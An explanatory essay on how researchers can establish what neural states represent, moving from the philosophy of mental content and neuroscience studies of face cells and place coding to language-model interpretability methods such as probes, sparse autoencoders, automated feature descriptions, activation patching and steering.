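# Establishing what a neural state means without labelled inputs

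## What does it mean for a neural state to be about cats?

Neuroscientists commonly describe brain activity by what it stands for, such as a face or a place in a maze, and researchers who study artificial neural networks describe activity inside their models in much the same way. The evidence for such a description is usually a correlation between the activity and something the researcher has presented to the system.

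Suppose an experimenter records two hundred neurons in a person's visual cortex while the person looks at pictures. One pattern of firing occurs when the picture shows a cat and seldom at other times, so she labels it "cat". The label comes from her list of pictures, which the person's brain doesn't contain. A colleague who received only the recording would have two hundred columns of numbers with no labels. Is the pattern still about cats? If so, what makes it so, and could the colleague ever find out?

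### Vehicles, contents and a space to put them in

Philosophers distinguish a neural state's *vehicle* from its *content*. The vehicle is the firing itself, which Frances Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes as a physical state with causal powers that produces behaviour. The content is what the state is about, here that a cat is present. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, illustrate the distinction with a car's fuel gauge, in which the needle is the vehicle and the amount of petrol in the tank is its content. An electrode can measure the vehicle but not the content, which belongs with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* entry calls semantic properties, such as reference and truth-conditions. The content "a cat is present" can be true or false, but a firing rate of forty spikes per second can't be either.

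When the vehicle is a population of neurons, it can be pictured geometrically. Each neuron has its own axis, which shows its firing rate, so the pattern across two hundred neurons at one moment is a single point in a space of two hundred dimensions. This space is called the *activation space* (neuroscientists also say "neural state-space"). A *feature* is a direction in that space, or sometimes a single neuron or unit, that an interpreter treats as standing for one thing. Neuroscientists often use "feature" for the thing in the world, such as the colour of a patch, but "property" is a safer word for that.

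Hacohen and Vishne have a two-neuron example of why directions matter. Let $X$ be how cat-like a scene is and $Y$ how bright it is (they leave both abstract), and let the neurons respond like this:

$$n_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}X + \tfrac{1}{2}Y, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}Y$$

A scene with $X=5$ and $Y=3$ and a scene with $X=7$ and $Y=1$ both give $n_1=4$, so $n_1$ alone doesn't determine either quantity. But the sum $n_1+n_2$ is exactly $X$, and the difference $n_1-n_2$ is exactly $Y$. One direction in the space therefore tracks cats and another tracks brightness, although neither neuron tracks either quantity on its own.

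Real populations behave somewhat like this. Hacohen and Vishne discuss a 2013 study in which Mante and colleagues showed two macaques a cloud of flashing red and green dots, some of which drifted left or right. A cue indicated whether the monkey should judge colour or motion. Most of the more than a thousand neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of variables, yet the population had roughly perpendicular directions for colour, motion and the monkey's choice. When the trials are sorted by colour, they line up in order along the colour direction, but when the same trials are sorted by motion, the plot doesn't show that this direction has anything to do with colour.

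The researchers could sort by colour because they had a record of what was on the screen. That record is a set of *labels*. A label is a description of an input, output or state, supplied by someone who already knows what it is.

Some facts about a recording need no labels. A *similarity matrix*, for instance, is a table of how alike each pair of states in one system is. With invented numbers, four patterns might give this:

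| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Anyone with the recording can compute such a table. A and B might be cat and dog. They might equally be bus and lorry.

### Why carrying information is not enough

The experimenter's correlation has an exact measure. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write $s$ for whether a cat is in view and $r$ for whether the pattern occurs:

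$$I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s|r)$$

Here $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a picture shows a cat before anyone looks at the neurons, and $H(s|r)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the pictures show cats, $H(s)$ is 1 bit. If the pattern occurs for 90% of the cat pictures and 10% of the others, $H(s|r)$ is about 0.47 bits, so the pattern carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about whether a picture shows a cat.

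That is a fair amount of information, but there are several reasons to deny that it amounts to content. Mutual information is symmetric, so the presence of a cat also carries 0.53 bits about the neurons, and nobody thinks that the cat represents the neurons. Mutual information also stays the same when the correspondence is reversed. If a mechanic rewires a fuel gauge so that it shows "full" for empty and "empty" for full, it carries as much information as before, because a driver who knew about the wiring could work out the fuel level, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know.

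Too many states carry information about cats for that alone to make a state be about cats. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, point out that information can only shrink or stay constant along a causal chain. A retina therefore carries at least as much information about cats as any later stage that depends on it alone. If information were content, the retina would be at least as good a place to look for the thought of a cat as any of those later stages.

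Pohl and colleagues accordingly treat information as one of four things that neuroscientists look for before they call a response a representation. *Sensitivity* is the share of the uncertainty about a property that the response removes, $I(s;r)/H(s)$, which is 0.53 in the example. *Specificity* is the share of the response's variability that is associated with the property, $I(s;r)/H(r)$. A response has *invariance* if it stays the same when other things, such as the lighting, change but the answer to "is there a cat?" does not. It has *functionality* if later processes use the information. According to Hacohen and Vishne, practically all philosophical theories of representation require some correspondence between a state and what it represents, and all deny that this is enough.

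Correlations alone can't explain how a neural state can be wrong. When a fox crosses the garden at dusk and the neural pattern that goes with cats appears, we would naturally say that the person has mistaken the fox for a cat. The state has the content that a cat is there, and that content is false. Over many evenings, though, the pattern occurs with cats and also with foxes in bad light. Its best correlate is therefore "cat, or fox at dusk", and by that standard the state was correct. We can explain away any apparent error like this, by adding its cause to the list of things the state is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* entry includes dogs and blows to the head among the unwanted causes. An account of content has to explain why the state is about cats and not also about foxes at dusk.

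More data of the same kind will not obviously help, because mutual information is an average over many occasions and a mistake happens on one. Pohl and colleagues describe a person who reports a line's tilt as 25 degrees when it is 30. The neural state may have had the content "25 degrees", or it may have had the right content and something interfered between the state and the report. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the state stood for on that trial. Frequent error does not show that the content is something else, either. People who cannot tell trees apart may usually be wrong when they take one for a beech, but Pohl and colleagues allow that their state may still be more sensitive to tree species than to any other property.

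A person can also think of a cat when there is none. An experiment on rats shows how neural activity can change while the scene stays the same. In 2008 Eva Pastalkova and the neuroscientist György Buzsáki taught thirsty rats to look for water in a maze by alternating between its left and right arms, as Buzsáki recounts in Scientific American's *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World*. Before each trip the rat ran in a wheel for 15 seconds, staying in one place. None of the hundreds of recorded hippocampal neurons fired continuously throughout the run. Many fired briefly, one after another, in a sequence that differed according to which arm the rat was about to choose.

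A defender of the correlational view can reply that the sequence did correlate with the coming choice. That seems fair, and Pohl and colleagues count information about the future as information about the world. But the reply doesn't explain how a state can be about a cat that someone merely imagines. Pohl and colleagues leave imaginings, hypothetical reasoning and goals out of their discussion because these can occur whatever the state of the world is.

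### The observer who sees both sides

In the same Scientific American article Buzsáki raises a more basic difficulty. Neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a rose receive electrical input from other neurons, and they have no separate route to the rose by which to check it. The experimenter does have one. She sees the firing and she sees the flower, and her claim about what the firing means comes from laying one record beside the other. Buzsáki concludes that changes in firing are "meaningful only for the scientist" in that position. He compares the case to Morse code, where dah-dah-dit is the letter G once somebody has learned the link. (His own proposal is that the brain gets its second source of evidence by acting.)

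Romain Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, makes a similar argument against saying that neurons "encode" things. He argues that a code informs by referring to things whose meaning is already known, and an animal that has yet to learn about the world has no known meanings to refer to. He adds that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that the firing does not carry. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes in response to a cat in a laboratory where every picture has the same size and brightness. Outside, a large bright dog might also produce ten spikes. The experimenter knows that she held brightness constant, but the spike count does not include that information.

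The article drew 27 commentaries, and Brette's reply, *Neural coding* (2019), answers several attempts to save the coding metaphor. Schultz and Gava define neural codes as the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity, but reject the idea that spiking cells in the heart encode running speed. Brette answers that their definition does not explain why the heart fails to qualify. Lehky and Sereno suggest moving from single responses to the relations among the responses of whole populations, which are the kind of relations a similarity matrix records. Brette answers that an observer notices those relations, and that the responses do not necessarily represent them.

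Brette objects to treating a correlation that the experimenter found as something the animal can use, but he does not reject representation altogether. He accepts that animals act on things that are no longer there to sense. For example, a cat can hear a click lasting 100 microseconds and then turn its eyes to where the click came from.

I take that narrower complaint to be sound.

 

Buzsáki's phrase is stronger than his argument supports, because a circuit can depend on a correlation even if no part of it compares the two correlated things. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons in monkeys that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. The monkeys' brains used this activity without containing a list that paired neurons with directions.

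### Why an inner decoder postpones the question

A deeper brain region that takes in the pattern and outputs "cat" would not supply the missing list, because its output is another pattern of firing, and we would still have to explain what makes that pattern about cats. Similarly, a computer program that opens an image file converts one string of numbers into another, and the person at the screen recognises the cat.

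Mirski and Bickhard, in a commentary that Brette quotes, explain why treating a neural state as a code cannot account for its being about cats. An interpreter of the code must already know about the firing, about cats, and about how the two are related, which is the knowledge the theory was supposed to explain. Adding another interpreter to explain it starts an infinite regress of homunculi, little people in the head who each need another to read for them. De-Wit and colleagues propose asking what the brain could decode, instead of what the experimenter can. Brette replies that a decoder, taken literally, maps a signal back to the domain of the original message, and the brain does not turn its activity back into stimuli.

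The regress does not apply to every sense of "decoder". Pohl and colleagues distinguish a decoder that a researcher fits to measure information from how later operations in the brain actually use a response. If the chain ends in something other than reading, such as a hand reaching down to stroke the cat, it needs no further reader. But it may still be unclear whether the hand was reaching for a cat, for something furry, or for whatever was on the sofa.

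### Three questions that are easy to run together

Much of the disagreement in this area comes from people answering different questions:

1. How can an observer find out what a state is about?
2. What makes the state be about that?
3. Is it about that for the system itself, or only for someone looking on?

Finding out what a state represents is different from giving it that content. With a fuel gauge, for example, an observer can find out what the needle stands for by filling the tank and watching. But the needle gets its content from the people who build and use gauges, as Hacohen and Vishne say of everyday representations generally, and the petrol level means nothing to the car itself.

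Pohl and colleagues are concerned with how to find out what a neural state represents. They say they designed their framework to organise how neuroscientists study representation, not to settle what a representation is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what makes a thought of horses about horses and not sheep. Buzsáki and Brette put the most emphasis on whether the content is available to the animal itself.

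The first dispute about what gives a neural state its content is whether anything in nature does. Hacohen and Vishne describe a mainstream view that neural states have "original" content, which doesn't depend on what any researcher thinks. Supporters of this view disagree about whether the content comes from the state's biological function, its effects on later stages, its place in a body and an environment, or a structural similarity between the states and what they represent. A related dispute is whether content is *narrow*, fixed by what is inside the system, or *wide*, dependent partly on surroundings and history. Hacohen and Vishne reject the mainstream view and argue that the contents neuroscientists assign depend partly on the researchers' own explanatory aims. Egan takes a similar position in a 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. Mace and Roskies write in *Vehicle realism,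 content pragmatism* that she accepts that the vehicles (the states that carry content) are real but denies that any substantive relation of representation ties them to their contents.

An answer to one of the questions can leave the others open. The experimenter's list of pictures may be an excellent way to find the cat pattern even if pictures have no part in making it a cat pattern. A state could also be about cats because of what it did for the animal's ancestors, but that would be of no use to someone who has only a recording. Brette's objection bears on whether Lehky and Sereno's relations among responses mean anything to the animal, but an observer might still use those relations to work out which state is which.

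### Where labels get in

A method that claims to do without labels needs checking at each point where somebody's prior knowledge could enter.

- *Inputs.* The experimenter knows that picture 17 was a cat. Most work on neural representation names its states this way. Labels can enter even when nobody writes "cat" next to a trial, for example when a researcher picks fifty animal pictures and fifty vehicles and then finds that the activity falls into two groups.
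- *Outputs.* Someone knows what a response amounts to. The builder of a network has decided that its third output unit stands for "cat", or the experimenter has taught a monkey that an eye movement to the left-hand target means "leftward motion".
- *A labelled reference system.* The recording itself comes with no names, but the researcher compares it with a second brain or network whose states somebody has already interpreted. If the cat pattern in the new system matches one in the old, the name comes across with the match. The reference system got its names from somewhere, usually from inputs or outputs.

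Researchers need labels to report that a method identified the cat pattern correctly in 80% of cases. Using labels only for this scoring, after the method has produced its answers, does not make its success less genuine. But if researchers try twenty versions of the method and keep the one that scores best, the labels have helped to choose it.

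## What do inputs reveal about a state's content, and what do they leave open?

A researcher who names a neural state after the inputs that go with it gets an answer that depends on which inputs she presented.

### Tuning curves and decoders

A neuroscientist studying a single neuron will often start with a *tuning curve*, which is the neuron's average response plotted against some property of the stimulus. With invented numbers, a neuron might fire 40 times per second at a face seen from the front, 25 times at a half-turned face and 5 times at a profile. A *decoder* runs in the opposite direction, from the response to the stimulus. The researcher fits a statistical rule on trials where she knows what the animal saw, then checks the rule's guesses on trials she held back. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

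$$p(s|r) = \frac{p(r|s)\,p(s)}{p(r)}$$

The term $p(r|s)$ describes how the neuron responds to each stimulus. The term $p(s)$ is how often the experimenter showed each stimulus, which the neuron does not affect. Suppose a pattern occurs for 90% of cat pictures and 10% of others. If half the pictures show cats, a cat is present 90% of the time when the pattern occurs. If only one picture in a hundred shows a cat, that figure drops to about 8%, even though the neurons respond to each picture in the same way.

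Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes a 2017 study in which Chang and Tsao applied these methods to face cells in macaques with unusual precision. They marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces. They then used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most across a set, to reduce each face to 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance (such as the texture and hue of the skin). Software generated new faces by choosing all 50 numbers at random. From the faces that made a cell fire, the researchers worked out the cell's *spike-triggered average*, a list $\mathbf{a}$ of 50 numbers, and they modelled its response to a new face $\mathbf{x}$ as a dot product:

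$$r \approx \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_i x_i$$

If $a_1$ is large, the cell fires more for faces that score high on the first shape component, which combined hairline, face width and eye height. On average, a cell responded to about six dimensions. Chang and Tsao could accurately reconstruct the face a monkey had seen from the recorded cells.

The list $\mathbf{a}$ has 50 entries because the experimenters chose 50 dimensions. If a cell had also responded to something that never varied among the generated faces, its spike-triggered average couldn't have revealed that.

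### One unit under different inputs

Writing mutual information out in full separates what the experimenter chose from what the neuron did:

$$I(s;r) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_r p(r|s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(r|s)}{p(r)}$$

The experimenter again chooses $p(s)$, which also affects the information through $p(r)$, the average of $p(r|s)$ over the stimuli she showed. The cat pattern carries 0.53 bits about cats when half the pictures show them, but only about 0.025 bits when one in a hundred does.

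Changing the kinds of picture shown can do more than reduce the number of bits. Suppose a unit fires at anything furry and nothing else, but an experimenter suspects that it stands for cats. Sensitivity is the number of bits divided by her uncertainty about cats, and specificity is the same number divided by the variability of the firing.

| Pictures shown | Bits about "cat" | Sensitivity to "cat" | Specificity to "cat" |
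|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cats, 50 buses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 cats, 50 dogs | 0 | 0 | undefined (the unit always fires) |
| 25 cats, 25 dogs, 50 buses | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

If she tested the unit with cats and buses, she would report a perfect cat detector, and if she used dogs and buses, she would report a perfect dog detector. If she used cats and dogs, she would probably discard the unit as unresponsive.

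She can look for this kind of mistake by asking what the firing tells her about cats once she already knows about the fur. Pohl and colleagues call this conditional sensitivity, where $n$ is the rival property:

$$\frac{I(s;r|n)}{H(s|n)}$$

For the mixture of cats, dogs and buses, the result is 0 because the unit fires equally at every furry thing, which is good evidence that it isn't a cat detector. For cats and buses alone, knowing whether something is furry tells you whether it is a cat, so $H(s|n)$ is 0 and the fraction is zero divided by zero. No analysis of those hundred trials can determine whether the unit responds to cats or to fur.

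Pohl and colleagues give the example of a neural response that depends on colour but may seem to represent ripeness if the experimenter uses a variety of apple that is red when ripe. Testing a variety that can be green when ripe would reveal the mistake, but the experimenter has to think of colour before she will look for such apples.

### What face-selective cortex would have to show

The fusiform face area is a patch of human cortex that neuroscientists commonly take to represent faces. Pohl and colleagues use it to show how their four kinds of evidence fit together.

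A researcher would usually measure the area's sensitivity to faces with a decoder, and its specificity with an *encoding model*, which predicts the response from the stimulus. Specificity can be low even when sensitivity is high. For example, a participant's arousal or mind wandering may make the activity fluctuate, which lowers specificity, but a decoder may average out the fluctuations and still detect the faces.

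Invariance has a formula too, in which $n$ is another property of the picture, such as the lighting:

$$\text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r|s)}{H(r|s)}$$

Here $H(r|s)$ is the variability in the response that remains once we know whether there is a face, and $I(n;r|s)$ is the part of it that the lighting explains. If activity doubles in bright light, the score falls below 1. We condition on whether there is a face because most people photograph faces in good light, so even a good face response would correlate with lighting. To test functionality properly, a researcher has to intervene on the response.

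Specificity and invariance tend to increase at later stages of visual processing, so judging by them doesn't favour the retina, as judging by information alone does. Pohl and colleagues note that a sophisticated model can decode an object's category from early visual areas, but that populations in the inferotemporal cortex respond specifically to category, and their responses are largely unaffected by the object's orientation.

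Still, a researcher can compute invariance only to properties she has included as $n$. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that every score is conditional on the experimental set-up, and that properties may be correlated in the laboratory but not outside it. Randomising the conditions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A failure of invariance also isn't always evidence against a representation. A brain may represent something only when a task requires it, so a response that disappears when the task changes could still represent that thing.

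### A face, or two dots above a curved line

Some properties also occur together outside the laboratory. A face nearly always has a face-like shape and an arrangement that resembles two dots above a curved line. Activity in the fusiform face area correlates with all three, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the activity represents faces rather than one of the other two.

An experimenter can separate these properties by showing the dots and the line on their own, as researchers on face perception sometimes do. If the cells fire as strongly at the drawing as at a real face, the arrangement predicts their firing better than the presence of a face does. But the cells may still represent a face rather than the arrangement. Their response to the drawing would then be an error, just as the person at dusk mistook the cat for a fox. Further drawings would show more exactly what makes the cells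 fire, but each new response would raise the same question of whether to count it as correct.

Frances Egan thinks the scientist chooses what content to assign a state. On Heemskerk's account of her view, researchers write "face" because they and their readers want to know about face recognition, and the word connects the finding to that interest. Egan calls such descriptions a *gloss* and contrasts them with the *theory proper*, which explains how the system performs its task. For Egan, the theory proper consists of the mathematical function the mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and facts about which outside properties reliably accompany the internal states. Content would belong there only if scientists sorted states partly by their content and a natural relation, not anyone's convenience, fixed what that content is. Egan thinks content meets neither condition.

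Heemskerk accepts the conditions and argues that content meets them in the macaque study. Chang and Tsao distinguished face cells that respond to shape, which are most common in the middle face patches, from those that respond to appearance, which are most common in an anterior patch. Both types compute a dot product, and each patch contains some of both types, so neither function nor location alone distinguishes them. Chang and Tsao therefore sorted the cells by what they respond to. One could object that a dot product with one vector is a different function from a dot product with another. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in the vectors, which come entirely from how each cell responds to outside shapes and textures.

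This shows that the explanation has to mention outside properties, but not yet that it has to mention *content*, since Egan already allows facts about accompanying properties into the theory proper. Heemskerk therefore needs a narrower relation. He requires that the system be able to detect the property and that its later stages be able to recover the information from the response.

His illustration uses "grue", a philosopher's invented colour that is green until 2040 and blue afterwards. In it, a neuron fires 50 times per second for green and 100 times for blue, so a scientist with a clock could use it to detect grue. But if the neurons it feeds treat every rate above 50 as 50, the animal can't tell green from blue, and grue cannot be the content. There is some evidence that scientists may decode information that the brain doesn't use. Grootswagers and colleagues, whom Heemskerk cites, found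 that only part of the information they could decode from brain activity was statistically related to people's eventual responses.

The restrictions exclude many candidates, but it is less clear whether they defeat Egan. In the macaque case, Chang and Tsao reconstructed the faces, so it is still a hypothesis that the brain performs the decoding. Heemskerk also agrees with Egan that calling these cells representations of faces, the example that began the dispute, is "merely a gloss". He defends a more exact description, in which the cells represent shape in a technical sense defined by the landmarks and components. The researchers built that description from landmarks they had marked by hand.

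### Probes and top examples in language models

Artificial networks are easier to study this way, because a researcher can record every unit and present as many inputs as she likes. A *probe* is the counterpart of a neuroscientist's decoder. The researcher takes sentences that people have already sorted, for instance into positive and negative film reviews, and trains a simple classifier to recover the sorting from the network's activations. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations, a linear probe computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ and classifies the review as positive when the result is above zero. The researcher then labels the direction $\mathbf{w}$ "positive sentiment". Because the probe is trained on human labels, it can only find distinctions that someone thought of in advance.

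A researcher can also start without a list sorted in advance. She runs a large body of text through the network, ranks the sentences by how strongly they activate one unit, and reads those at the top. If they share a theme, she takes that to be what the unit detects.

The sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can suggest a different, convincing meaning in each dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through it. The sources were questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. In the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of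 songs. In the question-answering passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To find out how common this was, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random, and asked whether each set had a pattern. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons and in only 4 of 29 random sets. But they also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets for random directions in the activation space, which nobody had reason to think BERT used. Each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

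Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the sources, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region for each source. Nearby sentences also tend to resemble one another, so whichever cluster lies furthest along the direction will look like a theme. The annotators also introduced some error, since a few found patterns much more readily than others.

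Some directions in BERT did keep their relation to a word across all four sources of text. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose through five bands. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. Chance alone would produce such a trend 1.7% of the time within one source and almost never in all four. A reader of the top ten sentences would be unlikely to notice the directions that held across sources.

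### Sparse autoencoders and automated descriptions

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network has more features than neurons and gives each feature its own direction, with only a few active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as $\mathbf{x}=\sum_j a_j\mathbf{f}_j$, where the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the feature directions and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the directions from the activations alone:

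$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a long list $\mathbf{z}$ of *latents*, the autoencoder's candidate features, and determines which inputs activate each one. The decoder gives each latent a direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and adds the active directions together to rebuild the original activations. Training reduces the sum of two costs:

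$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises having many latents active (some versions cap the number instead). This stage requires no labels. The result is tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers have a language model describe them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the text sequences that most strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model was then given the description and 100 new sequences, half of which activated the latent, and the latent's score was how accurately this copy identified that half.

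The describing model reintroduces labels. It can write "sentiment terms" because it has learned what the words in the text mean. It could not name what the latent represents from the latent's activations alone.

The test also makes a description look more accurate than it would be on ordinary text, because half of the test sequences activate the latent. Suppose a model using the description picks out 90% of the sequences that activate the latent and, wrongly, 10% of those that don't. The description scores 0.90. If only one in a thousand sequences of ordinary text activates the latent, fewer than one in a hundred of the sequences the model picks out there would be correct.

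### Random networks also earn good descriptions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores show that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised everything in some versions, kept the trained word vectors in others, and also used the models from before training. In a separate control, they kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred, so that the vector did not identify the word.

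Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used them to predict where the latents were active. In the largest model, the prediction scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. This agrees with a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

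Heap and colleagues suggest that a network with random weights can have describable features because the structure may already be in the text. If the input is a sparse combination of features, $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying it by a random matrix gives $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}$, which has the same sparse coefficients with different directions. The word "Stark" keeps a recognisable vector throughout the network, and an autoencoder can find it. One latent from a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The describing model described this latent as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

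Training makes a difference that the scores don't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded to many words and still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised models, latents mostly responded to one word or a few, and the more words a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to be. The researchers explicitly decline to conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title, which is about the metrics, fits the evidence better.

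In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the "Stark" latent could be both sensitive and specific to a word. But it lacks functionality, because the random network around it makes no useful predictions from that word or any other. A test that looks only at inputs cannot detect whether a latent has this functionality.

Controls from 2026 support the same conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model (Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters) unchanged and restricted the autoencoder's training. When they kept each decoder direction close to its random starting point, descriptions scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for normal training. But the constraint only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder trained freely. The encoder determines which inputs activate a latent, and the description is about those inputs, so a good score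 is not very surprising. A more informative control froze the encoder at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. Roughly 30% of those latents scored above 0.7. Descriptions do lose quality when the activation patterns are random, but a fair number of random patterns still look meaningful.

The same frozen encoder did better on a probing test, in which researchers pick the single latent that best separates two groups of labelled texts. Its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained autoencoder and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

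They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made each activation by combining about 20 of 3,200 invented feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are not the ones that generated them.

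Researchers can also check, without naming the latents, whether they recur across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes training several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points and matching their latents. On a GPT-2 model with random weights, descriptions again scored well, but the latents did not recur from one run to the next. This check therefore helps filter out latents that depend on chance in a single run. It cannot determine which of two descriptions fits a recurring latent, because a latent for cats and a latent for fur could both recur in every run.

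## Can content be read from what a state causes?

Two patterns of brain activity can occur for the same pictures but have different effects. If one leads a person to say "cat" and open a tin of cat food, and the other leads her to fetch a clothes brush, we would naturally say that the first is about cats and the second is about fur. On this proposal, a state's content shows in its *use*, meaning its effects on later processing and behaviour.

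A description based on inputs can miss how the model uses a state. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, discuss a language model feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model produce more words related to war. The inputs alone suggest the label "competition" and the outputs alone suggest "war", but together they suggest something narrower, the figurative kind of war in "trade war" and "bidding war".

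### Changing a state inside a network

To find out what a state causes, a researcher has to change it and leave everything else alone. In *activation patching*, she runs the network on one input, copies some of its activations, and inserts them while the network processes a different input. If $h(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces at the chosen place, the patched output is

$$f(x,\; h \leftarrow h(x'))$$

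which means "run the network on $x$, but force $h$ to the value it had for $x'$".

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence that introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". A competent model continues with "Juana". A researcher might suspect that part of a middle layer records whether the giver was named first or second. To test this, she replaces that part's activations with those from a sentence in which the first-named friend is the giver. If she is right, the model should now continue with "Kristi". She can copy the activations without labelling them, but she chose the two sentences because she knew how they differed, and she knew which answer would confirm her guess.

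*Steering* needs no second input. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, and reads what the model writes. She needs a source for the direction, such as a sparse autoencoder, and has to interpret the text.

*Vocabulary projection* doesn't even require running the model. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) and gives each token a score. A researcher can apply the same step directly to a feature's direction:

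$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

The model also applies LayerNorm, a rescaling, before its last step. The feature should promote the tokens with the highest scores in $\mathbf{w}$. This method treats the direction as if it reached the output unchanged, so it works worse for features in early layers.

### Describing features by their effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these ideas to generate descriptions of features automatically. In one version, they gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens from the vocabulary projection, and it wrote a description of the feature. In another, they amplified the feature while the model being studied processed 32 random passages, then gave the describing model the tokens whose scores changed most. They compared both versions with the usual input-based descriptions.

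One experiment tested whether a description captured a feature's effects. A language model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the feature was amplified, and did the same for each of two randomly chosen features. A judging model then read the description and the three sets of texts, and picked the set that it thought matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For autoencoder features in the main activation stream of Gemma 2, the judging model was right 49.2% of the time with input-based descriptions, 54.9% with token-change descriptions and 56.5% with vocabulary-projection descriptions.

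A second test measured whether a description predicted what activates the feature. A model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five produced more activation on average. Input-based descriptions did better on this test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed 85.6% of the time, against 74% for token change and 71.2% for vocabulary projection. Descriptions that combined inputs and outputs usually did best on both tests.

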